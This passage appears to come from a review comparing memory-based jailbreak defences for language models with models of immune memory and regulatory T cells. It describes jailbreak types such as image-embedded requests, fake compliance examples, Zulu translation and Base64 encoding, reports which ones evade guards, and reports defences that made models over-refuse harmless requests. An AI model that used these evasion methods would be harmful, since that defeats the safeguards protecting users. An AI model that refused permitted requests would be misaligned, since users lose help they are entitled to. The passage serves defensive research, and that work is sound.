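- The detection memory stores the prompt with its harmful answer, labelled as a jailbreak, and again with a refusal, labelled as safe. The detector trains on both.

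The training changes only a LoRA adapter, the kind of small correction that Shen and colleagues propose as a vaccine. The adapter sits in the model's last 15 blocks and the detector reads an earlier layer, so changing one doesn't affect the other.

Yu and colleagues also tried a version without the gist token, in which the detector read the final layer. As the model changed, this detector mistook a growing number of harmless exchanges for jailbreaks, and the model then learned to refuse them. On Meta's Llama 3, over-refusal reached 19.7%, compared with 0.2% for the full system. This looks quite like autoimmunity, because the defence was learning from its own false alarms.

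The full system did much better. Figstep and MM-SafetyBench put harmful requests into pictures, and I-FSJ fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying:

| Attack and model | Success without defence | Success with immunisation | Success in second half of test | Over-refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figstep, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 100.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.2%, 2.3% |
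| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 100.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.4%, 0.4% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 5.5%, 0.6% |
| I-FSJ, Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.2%, 0.2% |

Yu and colleagues report that the model needed fewer than ten Figstep jailbreaks to learn to refuse the rest. That fits the table, since 1.4% of 500 attacks is seven. The detector doesn't need to catch most jailbreaks. On Llama 3 it caught only 40%, probably because I-FSJ prompts averaged 3,061 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the instructions in its training data averaged 13. A few detections were enough because the attacks were so alike. The results were weaker against GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. GCG's success rate fell from 21.5% to 7.7%.

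To test whether immunity to one attack carries over to another, the researchers froze the model after it had learned to resist the first. A model immunised against MM-SafetyBench refused every Figstep attack, but 84.3% of MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded against a model immunised against Figstep. Both attacks show the model a picture of typed text, though MM-SafetyBench adds a generated background image. Since immunity to Figstep does so little against such a similar attack, there isn't much reason to expect it to work against a new kind.

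Yu and colleagues reply that their system keeps learning, so it can adapt to the second attack when it arrives. In a test with 500 attacks of each type in turn, Figstep succeeded 1.4% of the time, MM-SafetyBench 6.6%, and then Figstep again 0.0%. The model had therefore not forgotten the first attack while learning the second. But a real attacker might need only one success, and 33 of the 500 MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded.

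### Counting refusals by their opening words

These success rates depend on a crude measure. Yu and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it begins with a phrase from a list that includes "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an". If the library's chatbot were asked for the novel's ending, this measure would count "As an admirer of the novel, I can reveal that the butler did it" as a refusal and "Read it and find out!" as a successful attack.

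*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) shows how much the scoring method can matter. It scored the same replies in two ways. The first counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained no refusal phrase. The second used a language model as a judge to rate from 1 to 10 how fully the reply served the harmful request, and counted a rating of 7 or more as a success. For one attack on an undefended model, Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate was 97% by the phrase method and 27% by the judge, so most of the replies without a refusal phrase still weren't much use to an attacker.

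Yu and colleagues' near-100% attack success rates without a defence may therefore be too high. Their near-zero rates after immunisation are more believable, because the adapter trains the model to give a standard refusal, which the list recognises well. But over-refusal could be worse than reported, because a vague or evasive answer to a harmless question counts as a refusal only if it begins with a listed phrase.

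### A memory bank of hidden states

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, follow the immune analogy more closely. Their system, MAAG (Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard), leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate memory bank of hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a text. Leng and colleagues liken a prompt's hidden state to an antigen and the stored states to antibodies.

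MAAG labels a new prompt in four steps:

1. It finds the layer at which stored attacks and stored harmless prompts are least alike on average.
2. It takes the new prompt's hidden state at that layer, after the last token.
3. It retrieves the most similar states from the bank, then averages the attacks and the harmless prompts separately.
4. It gives the prompt the label of whichever average it resembles more.

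The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. To compute it, the system multiplies the matching numbers in two lists, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths in the geometric sense:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the closest stored attacks are (5, 3) and (3, 3), and the closest harmless prompts are (1, 5) and (−1, 5). Their averages are (4, 3) and (0, 5). If the new prompt is (3, 4), its similarities are

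attack: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96
harmless: (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.80,

so MAAG labels it a jailbreak. A prompt at (−3, 4) would score 0 and 0.80, and MAAG would label it harmless.

The rule cannot flag a prompt as unlike everything in the bank. It gives a new kind of attack the label of whichever group is closer, which may have little to do with whether the attack is dangerous.

Two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, therefore check the label. The first drafts a response. The second examines the prompt, the draft and the memory's label, and sends the draft back if it is harmful or if it refuses a harmless request. Once they settle on a result, MAAG puts the case in short-term memory, where later searches can't find it. Only new attacks and high-quality examples move to the long-term bank, which is a sensible precaution against storing mistakes.

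Unlike immune memory, the bank has to be rebuilt when an operator replaces the model, because hidden states from one model can't be used with another. The operator has to run the old prompts through the new model.

### MAAG's scores

Leng and colleagues tested MAAG on five small open models from 2023 and 2024, against six types of attack. The average scores they publish range from 0.74 to 0.94, but these combine accuracy with a second measure, F1, which is always at least as high in MAAG's results. Accuracy alone averages between 0.70 and 0.93. The table compares it with Llama Guard, a fixed guard that has no memory. "Zulu" is an attack that translates the request into Zulu, a language that is scarce in the models' training data:

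| Target model | MAAG, six attacks | Llama Guard, six attacks | MAAG, Zulu | Llama Guard, Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

MAAG has a better average than Llama Guard on all five models, but Llama Guard detects more of the Zulu attacks on three of them. Small models are poor at processing Zulu, so their hidden states may contain little information about the request in a Zulu prompt.

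"Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of attacks caught. MAAG's F1 scores match 2a ÷ (1 + a), where a is the accuracy, as they would if the tests contained only attacks. On such tests, a guard that flagged every input would score 1.00. Attack-only tests could also explain the surprising 0.92 for Zulu on Mistral-7B, because a guard that treated all Zulu text as an attack would do just as well. Leng and colleagues also tested MAAG on three collections that include harmless prompts and report very few false alarms, but these tests are separate from the results in the table.

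Several of the other defences in the comparison score close to zero, which makes MAAG look better than it should. GradSafe, which detects jailbreaks from a model's gradients, averages 0.64 on Llama 2 and 0.00 on both Vicuna models. It catches 97% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 but none on Vicuna, so its settings probably didn't suit the Vicuna models. OpenAI's moderation service averages about 0.05, but it is designed to classify openly harmful text, and many jailbreaks disguise the harmful request. Llama Guard is the most useful comparison, and MAAG beats it by a smaller margin.

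### Is it the memory that helps?

MAAG combines a memory with two agents, so its scores could come from either. Leng and colleagues switched off one part at a time on Llama 2 7B. These are the shares of attacks that each version caught:

| Attack | Memory and agents | Agents without memory | Memory without agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised characters (GCG) | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| Automatically evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 98% | 96% | 95% |
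| Repeated rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 76% | 57% | 72% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Encoded text (Base64) | 60% | 88% | 0% |
| Zulu | 19% | 16% | 3% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 50% |

With the same agents, removing the memory lowered accuracy on four types of attack and raised it on two, and the average hardly changed. The memory's clearest benefit was against PAIR, where it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on encoded text by 28 points. Alone, it caught none of the encoded attacks, which suggests that it labelled them harmless and that the agents, which receive its label, sometimes followed it.

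Better agents made more difference than the memory did. With GPT-4 in place of GPT-4o mini and no memory, the average was 78%. On Zulu, this version had an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the full system with the weaker agents. Leng and colleagues describe this as a fall caused by removing the memory, although 0.50 is the higher score. They conclude that every part of MAAG is critical, but their figures support that for the agents and not for the memory on this model.

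The case for the memory depends more on a second experiment, which tested MAAG on repeated jailbreak attempts and updated its memory bank after each round. On three collections of prompts, detection improved between the first, fifth and tenth rounds, but it stayed flat without the updates. This is good evidence that MAAG learns something, but Leng and colleagues don't report how closely the prompts in later rounds resembled those already in the bank, so the improvement may come largely from recognising repeats.

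They also report about 85% accuracy on jailbreaks that MAAG had never seen. They describe this as far better than fixed detectors, which missed more than 20%, but MAAG's errors were about 15%, so the advantage could be modest. Without a breakdown by type, it's unclear how many of the unseen jailbreaks were new kinds of attack and how many were new examples of familiar tricks.

### Storing the trick instead of the message

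A hidden state reflects everything about a prompt, including its topic. Several newer guards try to store only the method of attack, which should help them recognise variants. Hu and Hooi's system does this with written rules. If the retired-detective trick worked on the library's chatbot, the system might save a rule to refuse requests that ask the chatbot to play a character who knows the ending.

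The memory starts empty. A language model gives each prompt one label: "benign", "other" or the name of a known method. The system retrieves at most two matching rules, decides how strictly to respond and writes the reply. A judge then rates the reply for harm. If the attack succeeded and the prompt's label wasn't "benign", the system writes a new rule. The system doesn't need access to the model's internal activity, so it also works with commercial models.

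On Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, attack success fell to almost zero after the first 20 prompts for each of four types of attack. That is fast, but every test stream contained only one type. In Hu and Hooi's worked example, the prompt that produces a rule and the later prompt that triggers it differ only in the forbidden topic, so recognising the second takes little more than recognising a repeat.

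It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the memory. Hu and Hooi compare their system with AegisLLM, a group of agents that checks each request afresh and remembers nothing. These are the success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, according to the judge:

| Type of attack | No defence | AegisLLM, no memory | Hu and Hooi's rule memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories within stories | 14.6% | 1% | 3.5% |
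| Request hidden in code | 57.0% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Request nested in another task | 27.0% | 2% | 1.1% |
| Reversed text | 30.4% | 1% | 0.4% |

The defence without memory did nearly as well, and did better against one attack. As with MAAG, much of the benefit seems to come from careful checking by capable agents. Memory could still save time or money by replacing some of that checking, but it doesn't clearly do so in Hu and Hooi's system, which makes about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 43% longer.

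The rules also make the system refuse more harmless requests. Hu and Hooi tested it on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer. It refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory and 9.6% after it had learned from all four attacks, although they write in the abstract that over-refusal doesn't increase. They blame the classifier, which mistakes some of these prompts for attacks. They are probably right, but those mistakes cause few refusals until the memory contains rules for them to trigger.

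Other guards from 2026 combine records of particular attacks with more general information. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard with two separate stores, one of past jailbreaks and one of attack strategies taken from research papers and technical reports. The guard first compares a prompt with the three most similar past jailbreaks, which is a good way to catch repeats. If none is close enough, it looks for signs of the known strategies. This second search is meant to catch new jailbreaks that use known techniques, not new kinds of attack.

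*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of known attacks to help a model infer what the user really wants and which trick the prompt uses. An operator can add attacks without any retraining and choose how cautious the system is. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) stores attack patterns together with rules drawn from past detection failures. It also generates difficult variants in advance, much as Peng and colleagues did.

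Storing past attacks can easily make a guard refuse too many harmless requests. *Membrane* (2026) reports tests on AI agents in which guards with adaptive memories refused between 28% and 53% of harmless requests. The paper's own guard, which stores a harmless counterpart beside each attack, refused 7% to 14%.

### Updating guards that are already in use

In all of these systems, a person or a component other than the memory must first recognise a new kind of attack. Yu and colleagues use a detector that reads answers, and Hu and Hooi use a judge. The memory then shortens how long the attack keeps working, as IBM's antivirus system did.

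*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guard in commercial use, a small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, through six rounds of updates. Each round begins with a confirmed threat, either a new jailbreak technique or a type of harm that the guard doesn't yet cover. Three agents then prepare an updated version. Training starts from the current guard, which also helps filter the training examples, so each round concentrates on cases where the guard is uncertain. Over the six rounds, the guard learned to handle three new jailbreak techniques and three new categories of harm.

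Developers don't always have enough examples for this. *LiSA* (2026) considers services where failures are rare and show up only in occasional user complaints. It organises these complaints into reusable guidance, so the guard can improve without retraining.

Another risk of retraining is that a guard may forget old threats while it learns new ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate expert for each new threat and leaving the existing experts unchanged. Developers then need to update only the router that assigns each input to an expert. Similarly, the immune system responds to a new virus mostly by expanding a different set of lymphocytes instead of rewriting its existing memory cells. Yu and colleagues' model didn't forget in their test, but it had only two kinds of attack to remember.

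Developers can also train a guard against attacks that nobody has used yet. *DARWIN* (2026) trains one continuously against an automated attacker that evolves alongside it, which resembles the "safety wind tunnel" that Sun and colleagues proposed. The guard caught 95.0% of unsafe inputs on average across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. Training this way probably prepares a guard for new kinds of attack better than waiting for them does, provided that the automated attacker produces the tricks that people will later try. Benchmarks are a limited test of that. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that most of them stay the same as new jailbreaks appear, so a guard can do well on them and still miss later threats.

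## How specific should a memory of past attacks be?

Suppose the library's developers want their guard to remember the retired-detective jailbreak. If they store the exact message, a request to write the butler's diary will get past the guard. If they store something as broad as "questions about how a novel ends", the guard will catch the diary request but also block a reader who only wants to know whether the ending is sad. The immune system has a similar problem with microbes that mutate, and theoretical immunologists have calculated how broad a memory should be under various assumptions.

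Most of these calculations use shape space, an idea that Alan Perelson and George Oster introduced in 1979. Every antigen and every receptor is a point in a space whose coordinates stand for physical and chemical properties. The closer a receptor is to an antigen, the better they fit, and a receptor recognises any antigen within a certain distance. The larger that distance, the more cross-reactive and less specific the receptor is. MAAG's bank of hidden states works in much the same way, with cosine similarity in place of distance.

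### Dividing a limited defence

The body can hold only a limited number of lymphocytes, so more receptors against one microbe means fewer against the others. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014) calculated how to divide receptors among microbes to minimise the expected harm. They assumed that the frequency of each infection stays fixed and that the immune system has an estimate of it.

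Let Q_a be the probability that antigen a causes the next infection, and let P_a be the share of receptors that recognise it. The antigen meets receptors at random, so on average it has 1/P_a encounters before one of them recognises it. If harm grows in proportion to the number of encounters, then

expected cost = Σ Q_a ÷ P_a.

Increasing P_a, the share of receptors for antigen a, reduces the harm from infection at a rate of Q_a ÷ P_a². At the best division of receptors, this rate is the same for every antigen, because otherwise moving receptors from one antigen to another would reduce the harm further. If each receptor recognises only one antigen, P_a must therefore be proportional to the square root of Q_a.

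Suppose that 90% of attacks are of one kind and 10% of another. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in a ratio of three to one, so the best shares are 0.75 and 0.25:

square-root shares: 0.9 ÷ 0.75 + 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6
proportional shares: 0.9 ÷ 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 2.0
equal shares: 0.9 ÷ 0.5 + 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.0

Proportional shares give too little to rare attacks, and equal shares give them too much. With K kinds of attack, the loss is exactly K under either rule. Making shares proportional to the square root of each attack's frequency helps more when there are many rare attacks. If one kind makes up 91% of attempts and nine others make up 1% each, the loss falls from 10 to about 3.4.

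Mayer and colleagues mention that the same square-root rule had already appeared in a model of how to screen suspicious people. The rule therefore seems to come from the mathematics of searching with limited resources, and a security engineer could derive it without immunology.

It also depends heavily on how harm grows. For the same two attacks, the general solution gives these shares:

| Growth of harm with the number of encounters | Share for the common attack | Share for the rare attack |
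|---|---|---|
| Very slow (logarithmic) | 90% | 10% |
| In proportion | 75% | 25% |
| As the cube | 63% | 37% |
| All at once, after ten encounters | 61% | 39% |
| All at once, after two encounters | 100% | 0% |

When harm grows quickly, recognizing an attack late allows much more damage, so the rare attack gets a larger share of the receptors. But if all the harm happens almost immediately, receptors for the rare attack would seldom act in time, and it's better to have none. A jailbreak that does its damage in one answer may fit the last two rows better than the square root. Severity counts in the same way as frequency, so an attack ten times as harmful should get the same share as one ten times as common.

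### The price of breadth

Cross-reactive receptors can cover more antigens but may fit each one less well. Mayer and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the antigens form a bell curve along a line. They compared receptors with the same total capacity for recognition, so a receptor that reaches twice as far is half as likely to recognise any antigen close to it.

Broad receptors can protect as well as narrow ones until their reach is about 1.4 times the spread of the antigens. Up to that point, receptors of different types can spread out or bunch together to give the same coverage. Beyond it, the best repertoire is a single type of receptor in the middle of the antigens, and some of its reach is wasted where there are hardly any antigens. Compared with the harm expected from infection at the 1.4 threshold, the harm is 15% higher when the reach is twice the spread and 59% higher when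 it is three times the spread.

For less regular sets of antigens, the researchers used a computer to find the best repertoire. Its receptor types were spaced roughly one reach apart and covered the space with little overlap. Two individuals who had met slightly different samples of the same microbes needed largely different receptors, though their coverage was similar. Two guards could likewise store quite different attacks and protect equally well, so the number of records in a memory bank is a poor measure of its quality.

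In the model, receptors reach this arrangement without a central planner by competing for antigens. A receptor multiplies less if others already bind the same ones. Developers could copy this quite easily by adding a record only when no existing record matches the new attack.

However, the model doesn't include the body's own molecules, so a broad receptor never causes an autoimmune attack. For a guard, the main drawback of broad records is usually false alarms. The calculation therefore probably overestimates how broad a guard's records should be, at least where harmless requests resemble attacks.

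### When to strengthen a memory and when to let it fade

In practice nobody knows the frequencies in advance. *How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2018) treats memory as a running estimate of these frequencies. The system keeps a count for each pathogen, adds one after every infection and lets all the counts drift back towards their starting values between infections. If the counts for two pathogens are 8 and 2, the estimated frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. One more infection with the rarer pathogen changes them to about 0.73 and 0.27.

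It follows that an infection should strengthen a memory less if protection is already high. When harm grows in proportion to encounters, the best rule is

new share ÷ old share = √(1 + κ ÷ P²),

where P is the old share and κ depends on earlier infections and on what the system expects. If κ is 0.0003, a share of 1% doubles, while a share of 10% grows by only 1.5%. This pattern fitted antibody measurements from people who received a booster against H5N1 bird flu.

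The researchers also simulated a simpler rule that multiplied the matching cells 30-fold after every infection. Memories of common pathogens soon took up most of the repertoire, and capping the growth of each clone didn't solve the problem. A guard that developers retrain on every attack it catches could have the same problem, because near-copies of the most common attack would dominate its training data.

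How fast old memories should fade depends on how fast the pathogens change and how often new infections provide evidence. In the model, quadrupling the number of infections roughly halves the best lifetime of a memory. The exact rate of forgetting matters little, and forgetting has almost no effect early in life. This gives some support to Shen and colleagues' plan to let software "vaccines" expire. But an old jailbreak remains on the internet, where anyone can copy it, so deleting the record of one is riskier than forgetting an extinct strain of influenza.

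Memory is worth having only if few of the possible threats are around at any one time. Suppose about 25 of 100,000 possible pathogens are circulating. After around 25 infections, memory can prevent roughly half of the harm it could ever prevent. If all 100,000 were circulating, the body would need about 100,000 infections to get the same benefit. Similarly, a memory of jailbreaks should be most useful when attackers keep reusing a small number of tricks.

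### Memory of a moving target

Mayer and colleagues let the frequencies of pathogens change but not the pathogens themselves. Schnaack and Nourmohammad (2020), in *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory*, ask how specific a memory should be if the pathogen mutates between infections. They assume a trade-off, which experiments on antibodies have often found, between how tightly a receptor binds and how many variants it recognises. In one version of their model, the strength of binding is proportional to

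α × exp(−(αd)²),

where α is the receptor's specificity and d is the distance between the antigen that produced the memory and the one it meets now. Halving the specificity has this effect:

| Distance from the original antigen | Specific receptor (α = 1) | Broader receptor (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The broader receptor is worse against a repeat, about equal at a distance of 1 and much better at a distance of 2.

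Changes build up over repeated infections, so the best specificity depends on how far the pathogen moves each time. On the same scale, the most specific receptors are best if it moves by less than about 0.2, and broader receptors are better between 0.2 and 0.6. Above 0.6, memory has little value and starting a new immune response works better.

An immune system can't predict from a first infection how fast a pathogen will mutate. When Schnaack and Nourmohammad simulated pathogens with a wide range of mutation speeds, the best memory store combined highly specific receptors with others about half as specific, and neither kind could replace the other. Real B-cell memory is somewhat similar, with early, broader cells and later, more specific ones. *GuardrailAgent* uses a similar design, with one store for past jailbreaks and another for attack strategies.

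Broadly neutralising antibodies seem to escape the trade-off, because they bind tightly and still work against many strains of HIV or influenza. Most of them bind a part of the virus that can't change without harming the virus. A guard could similarly look for something that an attacker has to keep. An attacker can endlessly change the story around a request for the murderer's name, but a successful answer must convey who did it. This is a good argument for checking answers as well as prompts, as Test-Time Immunization does.

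### One shared memory or many separate ones?

A neural network that learns something new can lose what it learned earlier, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Learning and organization of memory for evolving patterns*, Schnaack, Peliti and Nourmohammad (2021) study a related problem in a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and can recover them from imperfect copies.

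Each pattern is a list of entries that are either +1 or −1. When the network meets a pattern σ, it updates the strength of the connection between entries i and j:

J_ij ← (1 − λ)J_ij + λσ_iσ_j.

The learning rate, λ, sets how much the new pattern counts, and each update shrinks everything older by a factor of 1 − λ. If the patterns never change, a very low learning rate preserves them all. If they mutate, the network has to learn faster to keep up. The best rate is approximately

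λ = √(8μ ÷ (N − 1)),

where N is the number of patterns and μ is the fraction of a pattern's entries that flip per update. With 32 patterns that each change by 1% between appearances, λ is about 0.009. At that rate, only about 6% of an old contribution is left after 320 updates.

Faster learning also opens up paths between the stored memories, and the network sometimes follows one to the wrong memory. This happens at a high learning rate even if the patterns have stopped changing.

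In the model, the solution is to give each type of pattern its own compartment, so that replacing an old version with the latest one doesn't disturb the rest. This works only if the network reliably picks the right compartment. When that choice is noisy, a single shared memory is better. The best arrangement switches abruptly between these two, and putting a few patterns in each compartment is never the best.

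The separate experts in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* are compartments of this kind. The Hopfield model suggests that the router that chooses between them is the most likely weak point, especially since many jailbreaks disguise what kind of request they are.

But a Hopfield network is far simpler than a language model. Schnaack and colleagues suggest their results might help researchers choose learning rates for deep networks, but don't test this. Test-Time Immunization tested only two kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much a language model would forget either.

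### When an old memory gets in the way

In 1960 Thomas Francis reported that adults exposed to a new influenza strain often still had more antibodies against the strain from their childhood than against the new one. He called this original antigenic sin. Immunologists now mostly use the term immune imprinting for the wider tendency of immune responses to favour whatever the body met first.

*Middle-aged individuals may be in a perpetual state of H3N2 influenza virus susceptibility* (Gouma, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case in which this seems to do harm. H3N2 influenza began circulating in people in 1968 and has changed greatly since. In 2017 the researchers collected blood from 140 children and 212 adults and tested it against recent H3N2 viruses. All but three people aged four or over had antibodies that bound to the virus, yet most middle-aged adults had no detectable antibodies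 that could stop it from infecting cells. Among adults, levels of these neutralising antibodies were lowest around age 50. Children aged 3 to 10 had the highest levels of all.

Infection didn't fix the problem in 14 middle-aged adults who caught a recent H3N2 virus. Their binding antibodies generally rose, but their neutralising antibodies were still low four to eight months later. Gouma and colleagues think that these people's memory cells recognise parts of the virus that have stayed the same since the 1960s and 1970s, and that antibodies against most of those parts don't block infection. A stable target is therefore useful only if hitting it stops the attack. A guard could have the same fault if it matched jailbreaks on shared features unrelated to harm, such as their length or their mention of a novel.

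Childhood memory can also protect. *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization* (Szuster-Ciesielska, 2026) describes research on H5N1 bird flu in which people whose first influenza virus probably belonged to the same broad group as H5N1 had about a 75% lower risk of severe disease, even though they had never been exposed to H5N1. For seasonal influenza, the protection is narrower. *Childhood immune imprinting to influenza A shapes birth year-specific risk* (Gostic, Bridge and colleagues, 2019) compared several explanations for the ages of more than 9,000 patients in Arizona. The data fitted lifelong protection within a subtype, such as H3N2, and gave effectively no support for protection across a whole group.

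Vaccines can leave a similar bias. In the winter of 2014–15, Canada used the same H3N2 vaccine as the year before, although the virus had changed. Szuster-Ciesielska reports that the vaccine was 65% effective in people who had received it only that season. In people who had received it in both seasons, its effectiveness was −33%, meaning they caught influenza more often than unvaccinated people did. People who get vaccinated every year may differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. The interference also didn't appear in seasons when the vaccine differed from the previous year's, or when both were close to the circulating virus. Averaged over many studies, repeat vaccination lowered effectiveness against H3N2 by 18 percentage points.

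Szuster-Ciesielska argues that researchers should separate memory that recognises related strains from a bias towards the first strain, although the two usually occur together. Such memory is often useful, but there is little evidence that the bias itself adds any protection. The bias can also weaken. People whose first exposure was to the original COVID-19 virus or vaccine developed more new immune cells against the Omicron variant after two exposures to it, but one exposure wasn't enough.

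The comparable danger in an AI defence is that the system relies on a poor match in memory instead of analysing the input afresh, as may have happened with MAAG and encoded attacks. The remedy in Schnaack and Nourmohammad's model is to limit how long a weak memory can delay a new response. A guard could do this by sending an input for full analysis whenever the closest stored record is only a moderate match.

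### Assumptions that fail for language attacks

Pathogens in these models mutate at random, but people choose their attacks. An attacker who knew that a defence used shares of 0.75 and 0.25 could use the rare attack every time, which would raise the harm from 1.6 to 4. With equal shares, the harm would be 2 whichever attack they chose.

Another assumption in the models is that the immune system detects every infection, but a guard can count only the attacks that it or someone else detects. The most effective jailbreaks may go undetected and so look rare in its records, and a rule based on frequency would then provide too little protection against them.

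Another difference is that lymphocytes compete for space in the body, while a computer can easily store millions of past attacks. A guard is limited instead by how many records it can consult for each input and how many false alarms users will tolerate. The square-root rule might apply to a budget for generating training examples, but only if harm falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples for each attack, which developers would have to measure.

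Shape space may be the weakest part of the comparison. Schnaack and colleagues assume that a mutated pattern stays closer to its own type than to any other. But an attacker can translate a request into Zulu or turn it into a picture in one step, which keeps the meaning but may completely change the model's internal activity. Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas protection between jailbreaks may not be, as Test-Time Immunization showed with MM-SafetyBench and Figstep. Shape space could describe this one-way protection only if the two memories covered different distances, and developers would have to find those distances by testing each pair of attacks.

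## What would a regulatory T cell do in an AI system?

A guard with broad memories catches more altered attacks, but it also flags more harmless messages. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, including 100 attacks. A guard that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only about 1%.

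A second check could look only at flagged messages. If it releases 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct flags, about 500 false alarms and 94 correct flags remain. Precision rises to about 16%, but the check releases five attacks, one for every 1,900 or so harmless messages it releases. That tradeoff is good if the attackers want something harmless, such as the ending of a novel, but perhaps not if they want help with a weapon.

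This calculation assumes that the second check does equally well on all the false alarms. Some harmless messages may fool both checks, for example because both react to the word "murderer". If the second check releases none of these and 95% of the rest, the gain shrinks quickly:

| False alarms that fool both checks | False alarms left | Correct alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 94 | 16% |
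| 10% | 1,450 | 94 | 6% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 94 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 94 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the second check only does harm, since it releases five attacks and no harmless messages. Reducing its overlap with the first check helps more than making it more accurate in general. With a 10% overlap, a check that released 99% of the other false alarms would still leave about 1,090, compared with 500 for the original check with no overlap.

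### What models of Tregs add

A plain second check is a fixed filter, whereas the number of Tregs in a tissue depends on what other T cells are doing there. Marsland, Howell and colleagues (2021) modelled this in *Tregs self-organize into a computing ecosystem and implement a sophisticated optimization algorithm*. In their model, T cells of type i multiply at the rate

Σ p_ix v_x (ρ − Q_x), with one term for each antigen x.

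Here v_x is the amount of the antigen, p_ix is how strongly the T cells bind it, ρ is the rate at which activated T cells multiply without restraint, and Q_x is the suppression by Tregs that bind the same antigen. Tregs that bind the same antigens compete for the IL-2 that active T cells release.

Suppose a T cell binds two of the body's own antigens equally well and ρ is 1. If suppression is 0.8 around the first antigen and 1.2 around the second, the two terms cancel when the antigens are present in equal amounts. But if the amount of the first antigen triples, the rate becomes 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the T cells start to multiply in response to healthy tissue. If suppression is exactly 1 around both, the rate stays at zero whatever the amounts are.

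Marsland and colleagues showed that competition pushes Tregs towards this even coverage. The numbers of Tregs settle at the solution of an optimisation problem, which is to minimise

½ Σ w_a φ_ab w_b

while keeping enough suppression to restrain every type of T cell. In this formula, w_a is the number of Tregs of type a, and φ_ab measures how far types a and b respond to the same antigens. The Tregs therefore cover all the T cells with as little overlap as possible, although no cell calculates anything. A foreign antigen that no Treg binds meets no suppression, so T cells still respond to it at the full rate.

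Even coverage generally requires more than about two types of Treg for each distinct self-antigen. With fewer, the model changes abruptly to a state in which ordinary fluctuations can set off an autoimmune response. Some evidence supports this. When other researchers gave Tregs of limited variety to mice that had none of their own, only 5 of 16 stayed healthy, while Tregs from normal mice reliably prevented disease. Marsland and colleagues acknowledge that such results have many possible explanations. As a better test, they propose reducing the variety of Tregs step by step while keeping the total number constant, and looking for a sudden change.

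It's also uncertain whether real Tregs are varied enough. Marsland and colleagues estimate that people have about a million self-antigens and a few million types of Treg. Bai, Choudhary and Feng (2026), in *The relativity of regulatory T cell suppression modes*, put the number of potential self-peptides above 100 billion and the number of Tregs in a mouse below 10 million, which is too few for two types of Treg per peptide. The model could still hold, because peptides that the receptors can't tell apart count as one, but nobody knows how many distinct groups there are.

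Judging by the model, a guard's average false alarm rate is a poor guide to how well it is restrained. Suppose the library's guard flags 0.2% of ordinary questions but 20% of questions about how to write a murder scene. The average may look fine until a crime-writing festival at the library brings in more of those questions. If the rate were the same for every kind of harmless request, the festival wouldn't change the average. A guard might also need as many records of harmless requests as of attacks, since the body seems to have about as many types of Treg as of ordinary T cells.

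The model is much less informative about missed attacks. Marsland and colleagues leave open how Tregs cover the body's own antigens without also covering similar foreign ones, and jailbreaks often closely resemble harmless requests.

### Silencing one alarm or lowering all sensitivity

A Treg can restrain T cells that recognise the same antigen, mainly by getting to the antigen first and stripping it from the presenting cell. Immunologists call this antigen-specific suppression. A Treg can also restrain whatever T cells are nearby, which is called bystander suppression.

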